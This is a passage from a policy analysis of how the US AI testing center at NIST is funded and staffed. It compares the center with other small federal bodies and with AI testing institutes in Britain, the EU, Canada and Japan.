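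Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the jobs lost. The senators wrote that roughly 90% of local partners had laid off staff or frozen hiring, but their source was an October 2025 briefing by the partners' trade association, which had an obvious interest in a high number. The figure also combines layoffs with hiring freezes, which are much milder. *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) gave nearly the same figure in July 2026, probably from the same briefing, so it should not count as new evidence that the share was still that high.

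The fixed amount in the law kept NIST from spending the $175 million on AI, but NIST could still hold the money while it redesigned the awards, missed its own deadlines and left agreements unsigned. The money has no end date, so NIST lost none of it by waiting. This looks a lot like the policy delays that GAO has called illegal elsewhere, though GAO's list of impoundment decisions includes none on the partnership.

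### What came back, and when

Congress responded in the 2026 act, which Schiff's office says repeats the $175 million and bars NIST from reducing the number of local partners or restructuring the network. NIST was due to approve funding agreements in eight states by January 1, 2026, but did not approve them until February and March, according to IndustryWeek's *8 States Return to Manufacturing Partnership Map* (2026). In the meantime, it removed those states from the program's official map.

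Putre (2026), in *13 Manufacturing Extension Partnerships in Funding Limbo*, reported that by July another 13 local partners were waiting and NIST was late with renewals again. A shortage of released money probably did not cause the delay. OpenOMB's *Industrial Technology Services* shows that OMB made $87.5 million of the year's $175 million available immediately. On September 15, two weeks before the fiscal year ended, NIST (2026) announced awards of just over $30 million for 11 states and Puerto Rico.

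The program changed somewhat when NIST revived it. NIST had invited applications for 13 states and Puerto Rico, with an emphasis on helping manufacturers adopt advanced technology such as robots. If the September awards came from that competition, two of the states were still waiting for theirs. The new emphasis might also mean that a state's partner offered less help with ordinary business problems, such as finding a new supplier. Lutnick was unable to close the program, but he seems to have got some of the changes he had asked for.

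The partnership's defenders have since sought to write protections into law. In March 2026, Kelly, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Democrat Jim McGovern circulated a letter, *FY27 Appropriations* (Kelly, 2026), asking for unusually detailed text in the 2027 act itself because "previous report language has been disregarded". The text would require the Commerce Secretary to renew every agreement, send at least 85% of the money to local partners, and make each award within 30 days after the previous one expired. Schiff's Senate bill, which has two Ohio Republicans among its four leaders, would bar the department from suspending a partner's funding unless the partner had failed to get a positive evaluation. Manufacturing Dive reports that senators of both parties also pressed Arvind Raman about the program before he became NIST's director.

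The president still requested no 2027 funding for the partnership. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee note that the committee's bill would again provide $175 million.

The same 2027 request would more than double the Center's budget, even though the Center has hardly any legal protection. The partnership, which has the strongest legal protection of any NIST program, has had to fight for its funding for two years. In the short run, the executive's support for a program seems to matter more than the protection Congress has given it. That protection becomes valuable when the executive stops supporting the program. Without the fixed $175 million, the partnership would probably have disappeared in 2025, and the Center has no comparable guarantee.

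### What so few cases can show

These five bodies are not a representative sample. They are included because public fights over them produced GAO decisions, angry letters and news stories. An office that lost its money without a fight, or one that received its money on time every year for decades, would be much harder to find. Four survivors and one closure therefore don't show that small federal bodies survive 80% of the time. None of the five is funded outside annual appropriations, the way the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is, so the sample can't show whether that arrangement works better.

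A few cases can still refute a general rule. The Office of Technology Assessment closed even though it had a founding statute, so such a statute does not guarantee that a body stays open. Nor does a fixed sum in an appropriations act guarantee that the money arrives on time, since the manufacturing partnership's did not.

It is much harder to tell from these cases why a body survives. Congress protects money in law for both the partnership and the chemical board, and both do work that voters can see in their own state. The Office of Technology Assessment also had its own heading in a spending act, but its main customers were members of Congress, and it closed. This suggests that local supporters matter more than the form of the appropriation, as does the proposed cut to the Marine Mammal Commission, which also has its own heading but few local interests behind it.

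However, the 1995 closure also differed from the other cases in that Congress was cutting its own staff, so members were not defending their power over spending against a president. The partnership and the board may therefore have survived because Congress dislikes having the president overrule it. Both explanations fit, and there are too few cases to tell them apart.

Neither explanation is encouraging for the Center. It doesn't have an office in every state or a list of local factories it has helped. Its natural supporters are AI companies, which might lobby for it but might also prefer less testing, and the national security agencies, which rarely campaign for another department's budget. A defense based mainly on Congress's authority over spending would also be weak, because Congress has never put an amount for the Center into law.

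### Open on paper

An agency can also survive and receive an appropriation while doing much less than before, so checking only for those two things can miss most of the decline. In the spring of 2025 the library institute still had a director, a website and a $294.8 million appropriation. But its events calendar had listed nothing since December, and it had posted no news since announcing its new acting director. In the first five months of the year it committed $89.9 million to eight grant programs, compared with $191.0 million in the same months of 2024.

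The signs of real work at the chemical board are the number of members and the age of its unfinished investigations. At the manufacturing partnership, they are signed agreements and the dates when money arrives. A local partner that goes two months without federal money can sometimes operate on state funds and client fees, but if its best adviser leaves for a factory job during that time, a later award does not bring the adviser back.

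The Center could decline in the same way without any official decision to close it. It could keep its name, its $11 million and its place on NIST's website while its testers worked on other projects or left. Congress would have trouble noticing, because the Center no longer publishes its research.

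## From dollars to staff and tests

Taken together, the budget rules suggest that the Center's ability to test AI models is fragile. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Testing advanced models takes scarce specialists, computing power and secure facilities.
2. An office can assemble these only if it can make commitments for longer than a year.
3. The Center's money is a yearly suggestion from Congress inside a much larger account.
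4. The Center could therefore lose its ability to test models without any vote in Congress.

This argument is right about what could happen. NIST could lawfully give most of the Center's money to another laboratory 30 days after writing to two committees. But the argument only partly explains why the Center is weak today, because it fits only some of what has happened since 2023.

### Specialists, computers and rooms

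The Center needs specialists. Of the 34 posts NIST wants to add to it in 2027, 29 are for scientists, engineers and other technical staff. Few people can design a good test of whether a model can break into a computer network, and many of those who can already work for the companies that make the models.

How much computing power the Center must provide depends on the model. A developer can run its own unreleased model and let the Center's staff use it over the internet, so the developer pays much of the cost. For a downloadable Chinese model, the Center has to provide the computers itself.

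Secure facilities matter less than the argument implies, at least for now, because the Center's tests are unclassified. NIST does have serious problems with its buildings. Robusto wrote that NIST's overall budget cut in 2024 had increased its maintenance backlog, and the 2027 request would reduce money for maintenance and major renovations from $128 million to $87.8 million. But the Center has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, according to NIST, so building problems at NIST's Maryland laboratories may not affect it much.

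The claim about long commitments is true of staff but less true of computing, which the Center can rent by the month. An engineer who gives up a company job wants to know that the new one will exist in two years, and all 34 of the proposed posts are permanent. NIST can also make longer commitments than "annual funding" suggests, because its laboratory money never expires and its career staff keep their jobs from one fiscal year to the next.

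The description of the Center's funding is accurate, although NIST has so far treated Congress's suggestion as almost binding. The remaining question is how much testing the money can pay for.

### What $11 million buys

The salaries on NIST's list average about $146,000. Benefits add 37%, bringing the cost to roughly $200,000 a person. Desks, travel and a share of NIST's administration are extra, so a reasonable guess at the full cost is $250,000 to $300,000 a person. At that price, the Center's $11 million pays for 37 to 44 people and leaves nothing for computing.

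NIST's own budget figures suggest a smaller staff. The table divides $11 million by several measures of NIST's cost per staff-year (one person working full time for a year).

| Basis | Cost per staff-year | Staff-years for $11 million | Covers computing and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits of the proposed new staff | $203,000 | 54 | No |
| Rough full cost, low | $250,000 | 44 | No |
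| Rough full cost, high | $300,000 | 37 | No |
| All NIST laboratory funding, 2026 | $370,000 | 30 | Yes |
| NIST's AI commitments, 2025 | $570,000 | 19 | Yes |
| NIST's AI funding, 2026 | $683,000 | 16 | Yes |

The last two rows are probably the best guide, since they come from the part of NIST that includes the Center. Going by them, the Center can afford fewer than 20 people if it spends the same share of its budget on computing, equipment and outside research as the rest of NIST's AI work does. But NIST's other AI teams may give out more grants, in which case the Center could have considerably more staff.

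An official headcount would settle the matter, but NIST's main staffing table gives only totals for all its AI work. Those were 81 posts and 67 staff-years in 2025, and NIST planned for 93 posts and 82 staff-years in 2026. Even these numbers may come partly from a formula. In 2025, staff-years were 83% of posts in each of AI, quantum science and biotechnology, which suggests that NIST applied one vacancy rate to all three rather than counting each separately.

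The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the Center's operating budget at $15 million, which it considers still too small for the tasks the administration has assigned. NIST puts the budget at $11 million. IFP's figure may include the $5.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which would bring Congress's $10 million to about $15 million, but this is a guess. If the higher figure is right, the Center could pay for 50 to 60 people, again with nothing left for computing.

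Of the $16.1 million increase in NIST's proposed expansion of the Center, $5.1 million would go to salaries and benefits in the first year. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, other outside services, communications and equipment. NIST seems to think the Center needs about twice as much money for tools and outside help as for the new staff.

That balance would shift in the second year. NIST budgeted for 25 staff-years from the 34 new posts in 2027, equivalent to everyone starting around January 1, which the current stopgap has made unrealistic. Once all 34 people work a full year, they will cost about $6.8 million. If the Center's budget stayed flat, it would have to cover the extra $1.7 million by cutting computing, contracts or something else.

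### Who will take the job

NIST groups its staff into broad pay bands. In its plan for the Center, 21 of the new posts pay $143,913 a year, 10 pay $169,279, and three support posts pay $77,771. These are good salaries by federal standards, but AI companies pay experienced researchers far more, often partly in shares, and federal law caps what NIST can offer. A larger budget would let NIST hire more people at about these rates, but not match a company's offer.

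Two of the proposed NIST posts are for a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that AI companies use for engineers and researchers.

Other conditions shrink the pool of candidates. The Center's employees must be US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers in the United States. They generally have to work in person, though the Center makes exceptions for some other kinds of collaborators. The San Francisco office helps because an engineer can move from a company to the government without leaving the city.

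The Center can offer staff interesting work, a public purpose and early access to models from several competing companies. Those attractions depend on the Center getting that access and on staff believing their findings will matter. A candidate who doubts either has little reason to take the pay cut, even if the Center's funding is secure.

### The price of a test

There seems to be no official price for testing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available. NIST plans for the Center to publish four testing and evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 at its present budget of $11 million. Dividing that budget by four gives a rough estimate of $2.75 million a report.

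NIST also gave targets for the Center with the extra $16 million. The last column below assumes the increase continues at the same level every year.

| Fiscal year | Reports without the increase | Reports with the increase | Cost of each additional report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 | 8 | $4.0 million |
| 2028 | 4 | 10 | $2.7 million |
| 2029 to 2031 | 5 | 12 | $2.3 million |

The falling cost makes sense because a new team spends its first year hiring and building tools. But these figures are probably higher than the cost of a typical test, since the same money also pays for standards work, negotiations with developers and any tests the Center does not publish. Costs must also vary widely between tests. Running a standard set of coding problems on a small model might take a few days, while testing whether a model helps novices with laboratory biology could require volunteers, a laboratory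 and months of work.

Congress does not seem to have better numbers. When the House Science Committee considered a bill on the Center by Representative Obernolte, a Republican, he proposed raising the Center's funding to $100 million, about nine times its present base. FedScoop reports that he then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the Center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's top Democrat, said she would have supported it.

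NIST's targets also suggest that more money would expand only some kinds of work. NIST wants to use $11 million of the increase for rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The remaining $5 million, nearly a third of the increase, is for research and for publishing evaluations, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Such evaluations may be useful, but they differ from tests for weapons knowledge.

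### Money that NIST did not use in 2025

NIST's AI program left a quarter of its 2025 funding uncommitted, which was more than the Center's whole annual base. This suggests that a shortage of appropriations is not the main thing holding back the Center.

Some of this was probably due to a general squeeze on staff. President Trump froze civilian hiring across the government in January 2025. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports 73 layoffs at NIST before the Center was renamed that June. Those layoffs would be less than 3% of the posts in NIST's laboratories, but they may have fallen more heavily on a new office because agencies can dismiss recent hires more easily than established staff.

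The freeze alone does not explain the unspent money, though. NIST's quantum science and biotechnology programs, which share an account with the AI program, worked under the same freeze and full-year stopgap but left only 3% and 2% of their funding uncommitted, compared with 25% for AI. Something specific to NIST's AI work must have slowed it down. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the Commerce Department renamed the institute and gave it new duties four months later. Managers who do not know what their office will be doing in a few months have good reason to postpone large contracts.

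This comparison is suggestive at best. NIST's figures combine the Center with other NIST AI teams, which may have caused most of the underspending. A single late contract could also explain much of it.

Between 2025 and 2026, NIST reduced the number of posts in its laboratories from 2,675 to 2,450 but raised the number for AI from 81 to 93, at least on paper. Lump-sum funding leaves the Center exposed, but in this case it seems to have protected the Center, since NIST could favor AI while cutting elsewhere.

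### Two directors in four months

The Center's troubles in 2026 had even less to do with appropriations. In April the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, but he left in less than a week. Officials reportedly pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian article that draws on The Washington Post's reporting).

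Chris Fall, who replaced him, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall's resignation became public on July 20, and he gave no public reason. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that he left while the administration was rethinking how to oversee advanced models.

Burns's dismissal probably did more damage than the loss of one manager. Most people with recent experience of frontier models got it at a handful of companies. If having worked for a company the White House has fallen out with can end a government career within a week, sensible candidates will consider which companies might be next. Raising salaries at NIST or writing the Center's $10 million into law cannot fix that.

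A firmer budget would not have kept either director in the job. The Chemical Safety Board has its own appropriation, yet it had only one member for more than a year and a half. Money for the Center would have stayed in NIST's account under any of the rules, and someone would still have had to decide how to use it.

### The halt in published results

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) relayed a newspaper report that the administration had told the Center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter. The halt was still in force in November, according to ABC News.

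Some secrecy is defensible. A report explaining how a model got into hospital computers could help criminals repeat the attack, and developers may share more if they know the Center will not embarrass them. But neither reason requires complete secrecy, since the Center could publish a short summary of its conclusions and withhold the dangerous details.

The halt also makes NIST's only published target for the Center, the number of reports it publishes, hard to interpret. If the Center tests eight models in 2027 and publishes nothing, it will score zero, the same as if it had tested none. Appropriators deciding whether the extra $16 million is worth it could not tell from public records which had happened.

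They may not get a quick answer by asking, either. According to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), Lofgren demanded on October 19 that Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Energy Secretary Wright respond to unanswered oversight requests.

The White House has also not released its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The office of the national cyber director then refused to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those documents, outsiders cannot easily judge how much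 access the companies have promised or what the Center is supposed to do with it.

### What the Center still produced

The Center has still produced a fair amount for an office of its size. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it used its first year's funding of $10 million to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart. After the change of administration, it evaluated the two downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

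It has also worked on how to test models well, which gets less attention. NIST lists a paper arguing that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their language model results. A model's score can change with the choice of questions or from one attempt to the next, so a small lead over a competitor may be due to chance. Other work includes an initiative to make AI systems that act on a user's behalf secure and able to work with one another. NIST also lists a publication by an international network of testing bodies on good practices and unsolved problems in measuring AI.

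The halt has not ended this kind of work. The Center's draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities is still open for comment. The Associated Press wrote that the Center has "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad if "research" includes methods. The Center has stopped publishing the research that would let a hospital, a bank or a member of Congress compare actual models.

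This pattern is hard to explain with money. The Center's $11 million base did not fall when the reports stopped. Guides and model reports also take the same kind of people to write, so a loss of staff would have reduced both.

### Backing from officials and companies

The events of 2025 and 2026 better fit the explanation that the Center's capacity depends mainly on its leaders, its political support and the cooperation of AI companies. Model access is the clearest example. The institute already had testing agreements with leading developers in 2024, and the Center announced three more in 2026, though its budget hardly changed between those dates. Getting the companies to sign cost the Treasury almost nothing, and Congress could not have forced them to sign by appropriating more money.

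The administration has kept this cooperation optional. According to Stanciuc, an executive order asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review instead of compulsory tests, so a developer could stop cooperating without breaking the law. Сизов reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for an independent standards body run by the industry, modeled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. If companies set up such a body and funded it well, it could compete with the Center for both models and staff.

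Political support for the Center has been just as uneven, and seems to depend on which White House officials have the most influence at the time. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control order to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the order by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. The Center was not central to the dispute, although it is part of the same department and exists to judge this kind of risk. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the pressure to reopen access to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, while another White House official pushed for terms friendlier to industry. In July the White House started a program to coordinate the repair of software flaws and did not list the Center among the participating agencies.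 Yet the Center was also reportedly due to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary testing standards.

Money still matters. Access to five companies' models is of little use if the Center has only enough people to examine one at a time. Developers may also lose interest in working with testers who take months to answer or never find anything. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support. It has an interest in the request, since a federal tester might spare it from dealing with many state ones, but it is also in a good position to know whether the Center's staff can keep up.

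The Center needs money, access to models and political permission, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. In the summer of 2026, another $16 million would not have produced any more public reports, because the Center was reportedly under orders not to publish any. If the administration lifted that order and more developers handed over their models, the Center would soon run short of staff, and its budget would become the main limit. Congress's failure to fund the 2025 increase would then matter more than it has so far.

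Budget rules also affect how much an office depends on political leaders. In principle, an office with its own appropriation can disappoint a Secretary of Commerce and still be sure of next year's payroll. The Center's managers know that NIST can move their money after a short notice, which gives them a reason to avoid a fight over publication. This could be the most important effect of the lump sum, though it would not appear in the accounts. However, there is no direct evidence of this effect, and officials with safer budgets also tend to obey the people who can fire them.

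### Closer to the White House

Some people reasonably hope that the Center's informal reporting to the White House will bring it more funding. Officials who see the Center's results every week are more likely to defend it when OMB prepares the next budget. They could also ask for an exception in a stopgap funding bill, persuade another agency to lend staff, or settle disputes with the Commerce Department that a small office inside NIST would otherwise lose.

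So far the timing does not support it. The administration asked Congress to more than double the Center's budget months before the Associated Press reported the closer relationship in November. Since then, the Center has received no additional appropriation, and none of the White House's known requests for stopgap exceptions covers it. Congress would have to approve the money in any case, and the same Congress rejected the president's proposed cuts to NIST's laboratories for 2026.

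The new arrangement could make an increase harder to get. The Center has had support from both parties in Congress, partly because NIST has a reputation for neutral technical work. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Lofgren, a Democrat, was ready to vote for $100 million when the Center was an obscure part of a measurement agency. Her party will control the Senate from January, and it may be less generous if it comes to see the Center as part of the president's staff.

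## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and others fund their institutes

Britain has already moved its AI testing body close to the head of government. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and moved one of its directorates, the AI Security Institute, to the Cabinet Office. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, presents these changes as the prime minister's own decision. The institute has far more money than the Center but little more legal protection.

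### The British institute's budget and staff

In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published a plan to give the institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. (The British fiscal year runs from April 1 to March 31.) The department raised the first figure to £69 million before the fiscal year ended, so the budget fell by 13% in April 2026. DSIT meant the £60 million to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million will buy nearly 6% less in 2029–30 than in 2026–27.

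These figures cover research and development, so the institute may also have administrative costs. They are hard to compare with earlier years because DSIT recorded no research spending for the institute in 2024–25. Although the institute had opened in 2023, DSIT's explanation was that it was "established at the start of 2025-26". The department probably meant that the institute first got its own budget line that year.

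In October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or about $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If this covers the three years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year. Even without the increase, the institute's £60 million (about $80 million) is more than seven times the Center's base.

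According to DSIT's annual report (2026), the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The Center could employ about half as many technical staff if it spent its whole $11 million on salaries and benefits.

### A four-year plan and a yearly vote

The £60 million a year comes from a spending review, in which the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years. The June 2025 review set day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and capital budgets until March 2030. The British government counts research as capital spending, even when the money pays researchers' salaries, so the institute's budget was set until March 2030. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute's £240 million was part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan.

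Parliament votes money one year at a time, so a spending review does not authorize anyone to spend. The government requests the money in documents called Supply Estimates, which Parliament turns into law. The Main Estimates usually pass in July, and the Supplementary Estimates adjust them near the end of the financial year. According to HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026), members of Parliament can propose to reduce the amounts but not to increase them.

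Parliament approves a few large spending limits for each department and a description of what it may spend the money on, but does not vote on the institute separately. For 2026–27, DSIT (2026) requested a capital limit of £15.2 billion, and the institute's £60 million was about 0.4% of that. By comparison, the Center's base is 1.3% of NIST's laboratory funding.

Within each limit, the department may move money between programs. The British call this virement, which closely resembles reprogramming in the United States. The Treasury used to approve these moves, but it has since delegated the decision to departments, subject to some rules. To turn capital money into day-to-day money, a department must still ask Parliament to change the limits.

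The institute has no founding law either. Treasury rules require a service to have legal authority beyond the yearly spending act, with narrow exceptions such as services that are small or will last no more than two years. The institute's spending therefore probably rests on the Science and Technology Act 1965, which gives ministers a general power to pay for research. The Center relies on NIST's statute in much the same way.

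### Why Britain does not have shutdowns

The British fiscal year starts in April, more than three months before Parliament usually approves that year's Main Estimates. To cover the gap, Parliament approves an advance, called a Vote on Account, before the year begins. The advance is normally 45% of the amount already voted for the year then ending, enough to last until about mid-September if a department spends evenly.

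The government can ask for more or less than 45% if a department's spending will be unusual in the early months. HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2026-27 Vote on Account* (2026) set DSIT's capital advance at 59% of its previous total, enough for about seven months. The advance covers only existing services, a restriction similar to the American ban on new starts. A department can seek a temporary advance from the Contingencies Fund for urgent spending that Parliament has not yet approved.

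Britain schedules the advance every year, whereas Congress often passes a stopgap at the last moment. If an election interrupts the Main Estimates, the new government can present them again while departments spend from the advance.

The other reason is political. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and the unelected House of Lords can delay a money bill by only about a month. A government that could not get its spending through the Commons would almost certainly have to resign or call an election. In the United States, the president, the House and the Senate can fail to agree on a budget and stay in office while federal offices close.

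The British institute therefore does not have to plan for a shutdown like the 43-day one that interrupted NIST's work in 2025. It can also start the year knowing roughly how much it will receive, because the government that wrote the budget usually has the votes to pass it.

### How a minister could shrink the institute quietly

The easiest method would be to stop hiring. Suppose a minister left posts vacant in spring, so that by autumn the institute was on course to spend £6 million less than planned. Without announcing a cut, the department could give that money to another program and then argue that the institute needed only £54 million the following year.

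DSIT's rules openly allowed this sort of change. The department called its published research budgets "a guide" and planned to take money from programs that underspent or performed badly. It also listed the budgets it could not take money from without the Treasury's permission, and the institute's was not among them.

Large budget changes within a year are common. In 2025–26 DSIT cut the Office for Life Sciences' research budget from £129 million to £22.3 million. Most of this cut was probably harmless, since the money went to other departments, the governments of Scotland and Wales, and the national research funder. But it shows that a program's published budget offers little constraint, because Parliament approved the department's new totals without voting separately on that office.

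DSIT might not have to explain a big cut to the institute's budget. Its main spending tables group programs under broad headings, and the institute probably falls under the one for AI, broadband and the media, which has £451.1 million in capital for 2026–27. Halving the institute's budget would change that heading by less than 7%. DSIT normally explains changes above 10%, or above 5% if they exceed £200 million.

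The department disclosed this year's 13% cut in a separate table of research spending, which it published at a parliamentary committee's request. It gave one sentence of explanation, attributing the cut to the spending review. Now that the institute has left DSIT, whether its budget line stays public may depend on another committee asking the Cabinet Office for it.

American rules are stricter than British ones about changing how money is spent. NIST generally has to notify Congress 30 days before a large reprogramming, whereas a British department can usually report a similar change afterwards. Britain also has no equivalent of the Impoundment Control Act, so ministers may spend less than Parliament allowed. But British rules are stricter about when money is spent. The British institute's unused spending authority lapses every March 31, while the Center's money does not expire. The Treasury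 can let a department carry some of its budget into the next year, but Parliament has to vote the money again.

Ministers can also change the institute's name and focus quickly. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced on February 14, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Under section 505, an American department would probably have to write to Congress a month before renaming an office.

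### The move to the Cabinet Office

Moving the institute is likely to be harder than renaming it. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that rearranging departments takes time and energy and creates uncertainty, and noted that DSIT had only just recovered from its last reorganization. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, said such changes take 12 months, or three generations of frontier models.

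Tarassenko asked the government to assure him that the institute would keep its momentum. In reply, minister Ruth Anderson pointed to the new AI minister's seat at cabinet meetings. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that she also confirmed the national research funder would keep its £9.22 billion budget, but it mentions no similar promise for the institute.

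If the institute moves to another department, its budget has to move too. One department can give part of its budget to another through what the Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Supply Estimates* calls a Budget Cover Transfer, which usually takes effect in the Supplementary Estimates. When the government moved its cybersecurity staff from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, it transferred their budget many months later, in that year's Supplementary Estimates. Departments can settle payments between themselves in the meantime, so the delay need not stop the institute's work.

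The move also changes the institute's position among its neighbors. The Cabinet Office had a voted capital budget of about £480 million in 2025–26, and the institute's £60 million would equal about an eighth of that. A cut would be easier to notice than it was inside DSIT's £15.2 billion. But if the Cabinet Office ran short of capital money, the institute would also be one of the few places where it could find a large amount. (The other functions now moving in and out will change these proportions.)

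### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Unlike the American and British bodies, it enforces a law, the EU's 2024 AI Act, which makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff. Many write guidance, fund European AI projects or handle legal questions, so this figure is not comparable to the British institute's count of technical staff.

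The office's funding starts with the multiannual financial framework, which caps the main categories of EU spending for seven years, currently 2021 to 2027. All member governments have to agree on a new framework, and the European Parliament must consent. If they are late, the caps from the final year of the old framework automatically stay in force under the EU's treaties.

Within those caps, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt a budget every year. The AI Office does not have its own section in it. Much of the work the office contracts out depends on money from Digital Europe, a technology program that began with about €7.6 billion for the seven years. In 2025, for example, the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help with assessing AI risks, including those from weapons and cyberattacks. Digital Europe also ends in 2027, and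 extending the spending caps would not by itself renew it.

The Commission may move money within a budget chapter on its own authority, and make limited transfers between chapters. Larger changes generally need approval from the Parliament and the Council. An official could therefore divert money from the AI Office to other uses within the same chapter fairly easily, as at NIST.

For the AI Office, posts are harder to get than money. A table in each yearly budget limits how many permanent and temporary posts the Commission may fill at each grade. The Commission also promised to keep its total staff stable during the current framework, so a new permanent post at the AI Office usually means one fewer somewhere else, even if the office can pay the salary.

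Contract staff do not count against the table, so hiring them is an obvious way around it. When the AI Office started hiring technology specialists in 2024, it advertised contract jobs. The usual contract for this kind of work can last at most six years, including renewals, so a specialist who joined in 2024 would have to leave or find another kind of post by 2030. This seems poorly suited to work that depends on experience, although many AI researchers would change jobs within six years anyway.

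### One-twelfth at a time

If the EU has not adopted a budget by January 1, it uses a system called provisional twelfths. Under Article 315 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's amount or of the amount in the new draft budget, whichever is lower, each month for each budget chapter.

Suppose a chapter had €120 million last year. If the draft budget raises it to €180 million, the monthly limit stays at €10 million. If the draft cuts it to €96 million, the limit falls to €8 million. The Council can allow more spending if the Commission proposes it, and the Parliament can then reduce the extra amount.

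The limits are looser for new contracts. At the start of the year, the Commission can commit up to a quarter of the previous year's total for a chapter, plus another twelfth for each month that passes. The AI Office could therefore sign a large testing contract in January and pay for it over the following months.

Like an American stopgap, provisional twelfths hold spending near last year's level, but they start automatically, while Congress has to pass each stopgap. The EU last needed them in the 1980s, so few people now working in its institutions have worked under them.

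The American system better protects agencies from cuts that legislators have not approved. Under the 2027 stopgap, NIST's laboratories receive about $70 million a month. If the EU rule applied and the president's lower request counted as the draft budget, they would receive about $61 million. The executive could then impose most of its cut just by proposing it and waiting. The two systems would affect the Center in the same way, because both delay increases.

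### Canada and Japan

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute is part of the federal industry department and pays for some research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. Its budget averages C$10 million a year, less than the Center receives, but the five-year commitment makes it easier to fund multi-year projects.

The promise does not guarantee the money. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Examining Public Spending* explains that the federal budget has no legal authority of its own, so Parliament has to approve spending separately. As in Britain, Canada's Parliament provides interim money at the start of the year while it considers the full request.

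Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The agency works under multi-year plans and has some freedom to divide its yearly government grant among its activities. Like the Center, the Japanese institute therefore depends on a larger technical agency's willingness to fund it. If Japan's parliament is late with the budget, it can pass a provisional one for essential spending.

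The table compares the main rules.

| Body | Legal basis | Length of funding | Who may move the money | What happens if the budget is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | NIST's general statute | Yearly, but the money does not expire | NIST, with notice of larger changes | A stopgap law or a shutdown |
| British institute | No law of its own | Plan to March 2030, with yearly votes | Its department, within each voted limit | An advance covers the first months |
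| EU AI Office | Commission decision and the AI Act | Seven-year caps, with yearly budgets | The Commission, within limits | Monthly twelfths start automatically |
| Canadian institute | No law of its own | Five-year promise, with yearly votes | Its department, within each voted amount | Parliament provides interim money |
| Japanese institute | Its host agency's statute | Multi-year plan, with a yearly grant | Mainly its host agency | Parliament passes a provisional budget |

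### Whether the rules made the British institute stronger

The British institute has a larger budget than the Center, more technical staff and a published plan that runs to 2030. The budget rules might explain these differences, since an engineer deciding whether to join can see several years of planned funding, and managers can sign contracts without worrying about a government shutdown interrupting a test.

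But the dates fit a simpler explanation, that British governments chose to spend more. In 2023 the government promised £100 million to the task force that became the institute, two years before the current plan existed. The 2025 spending review then cut the institute's budget and froze it. The £120 million increase that ministers announced in October 2026 was also a choice, made between spending reviews. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) mentions the next review, which could replace the present plan before 2030.

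The two bodies would still be unequal if they swapped budget rules, because their funding differs so much. The Center would be small on $11 million a year even if it had a four-year plan and never faced a shutdown. Under American rules, the British institute would lose time to stopgap funding and notices to Congress, but its $80 million a year would still let it employ far more people than the Center does.

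The rules do affect how quickly a government can act on its choices. Congress still hasn't decided whether to increase the Center's budget to $28 million, whereas a British government with a secure majority would probably have had the money by summer. The increase would close about a quarter of the gap between the two budgets. The $47.7 million that NIST requested for AI in 2025 might have closed more of it, depending on how much went to the Center.

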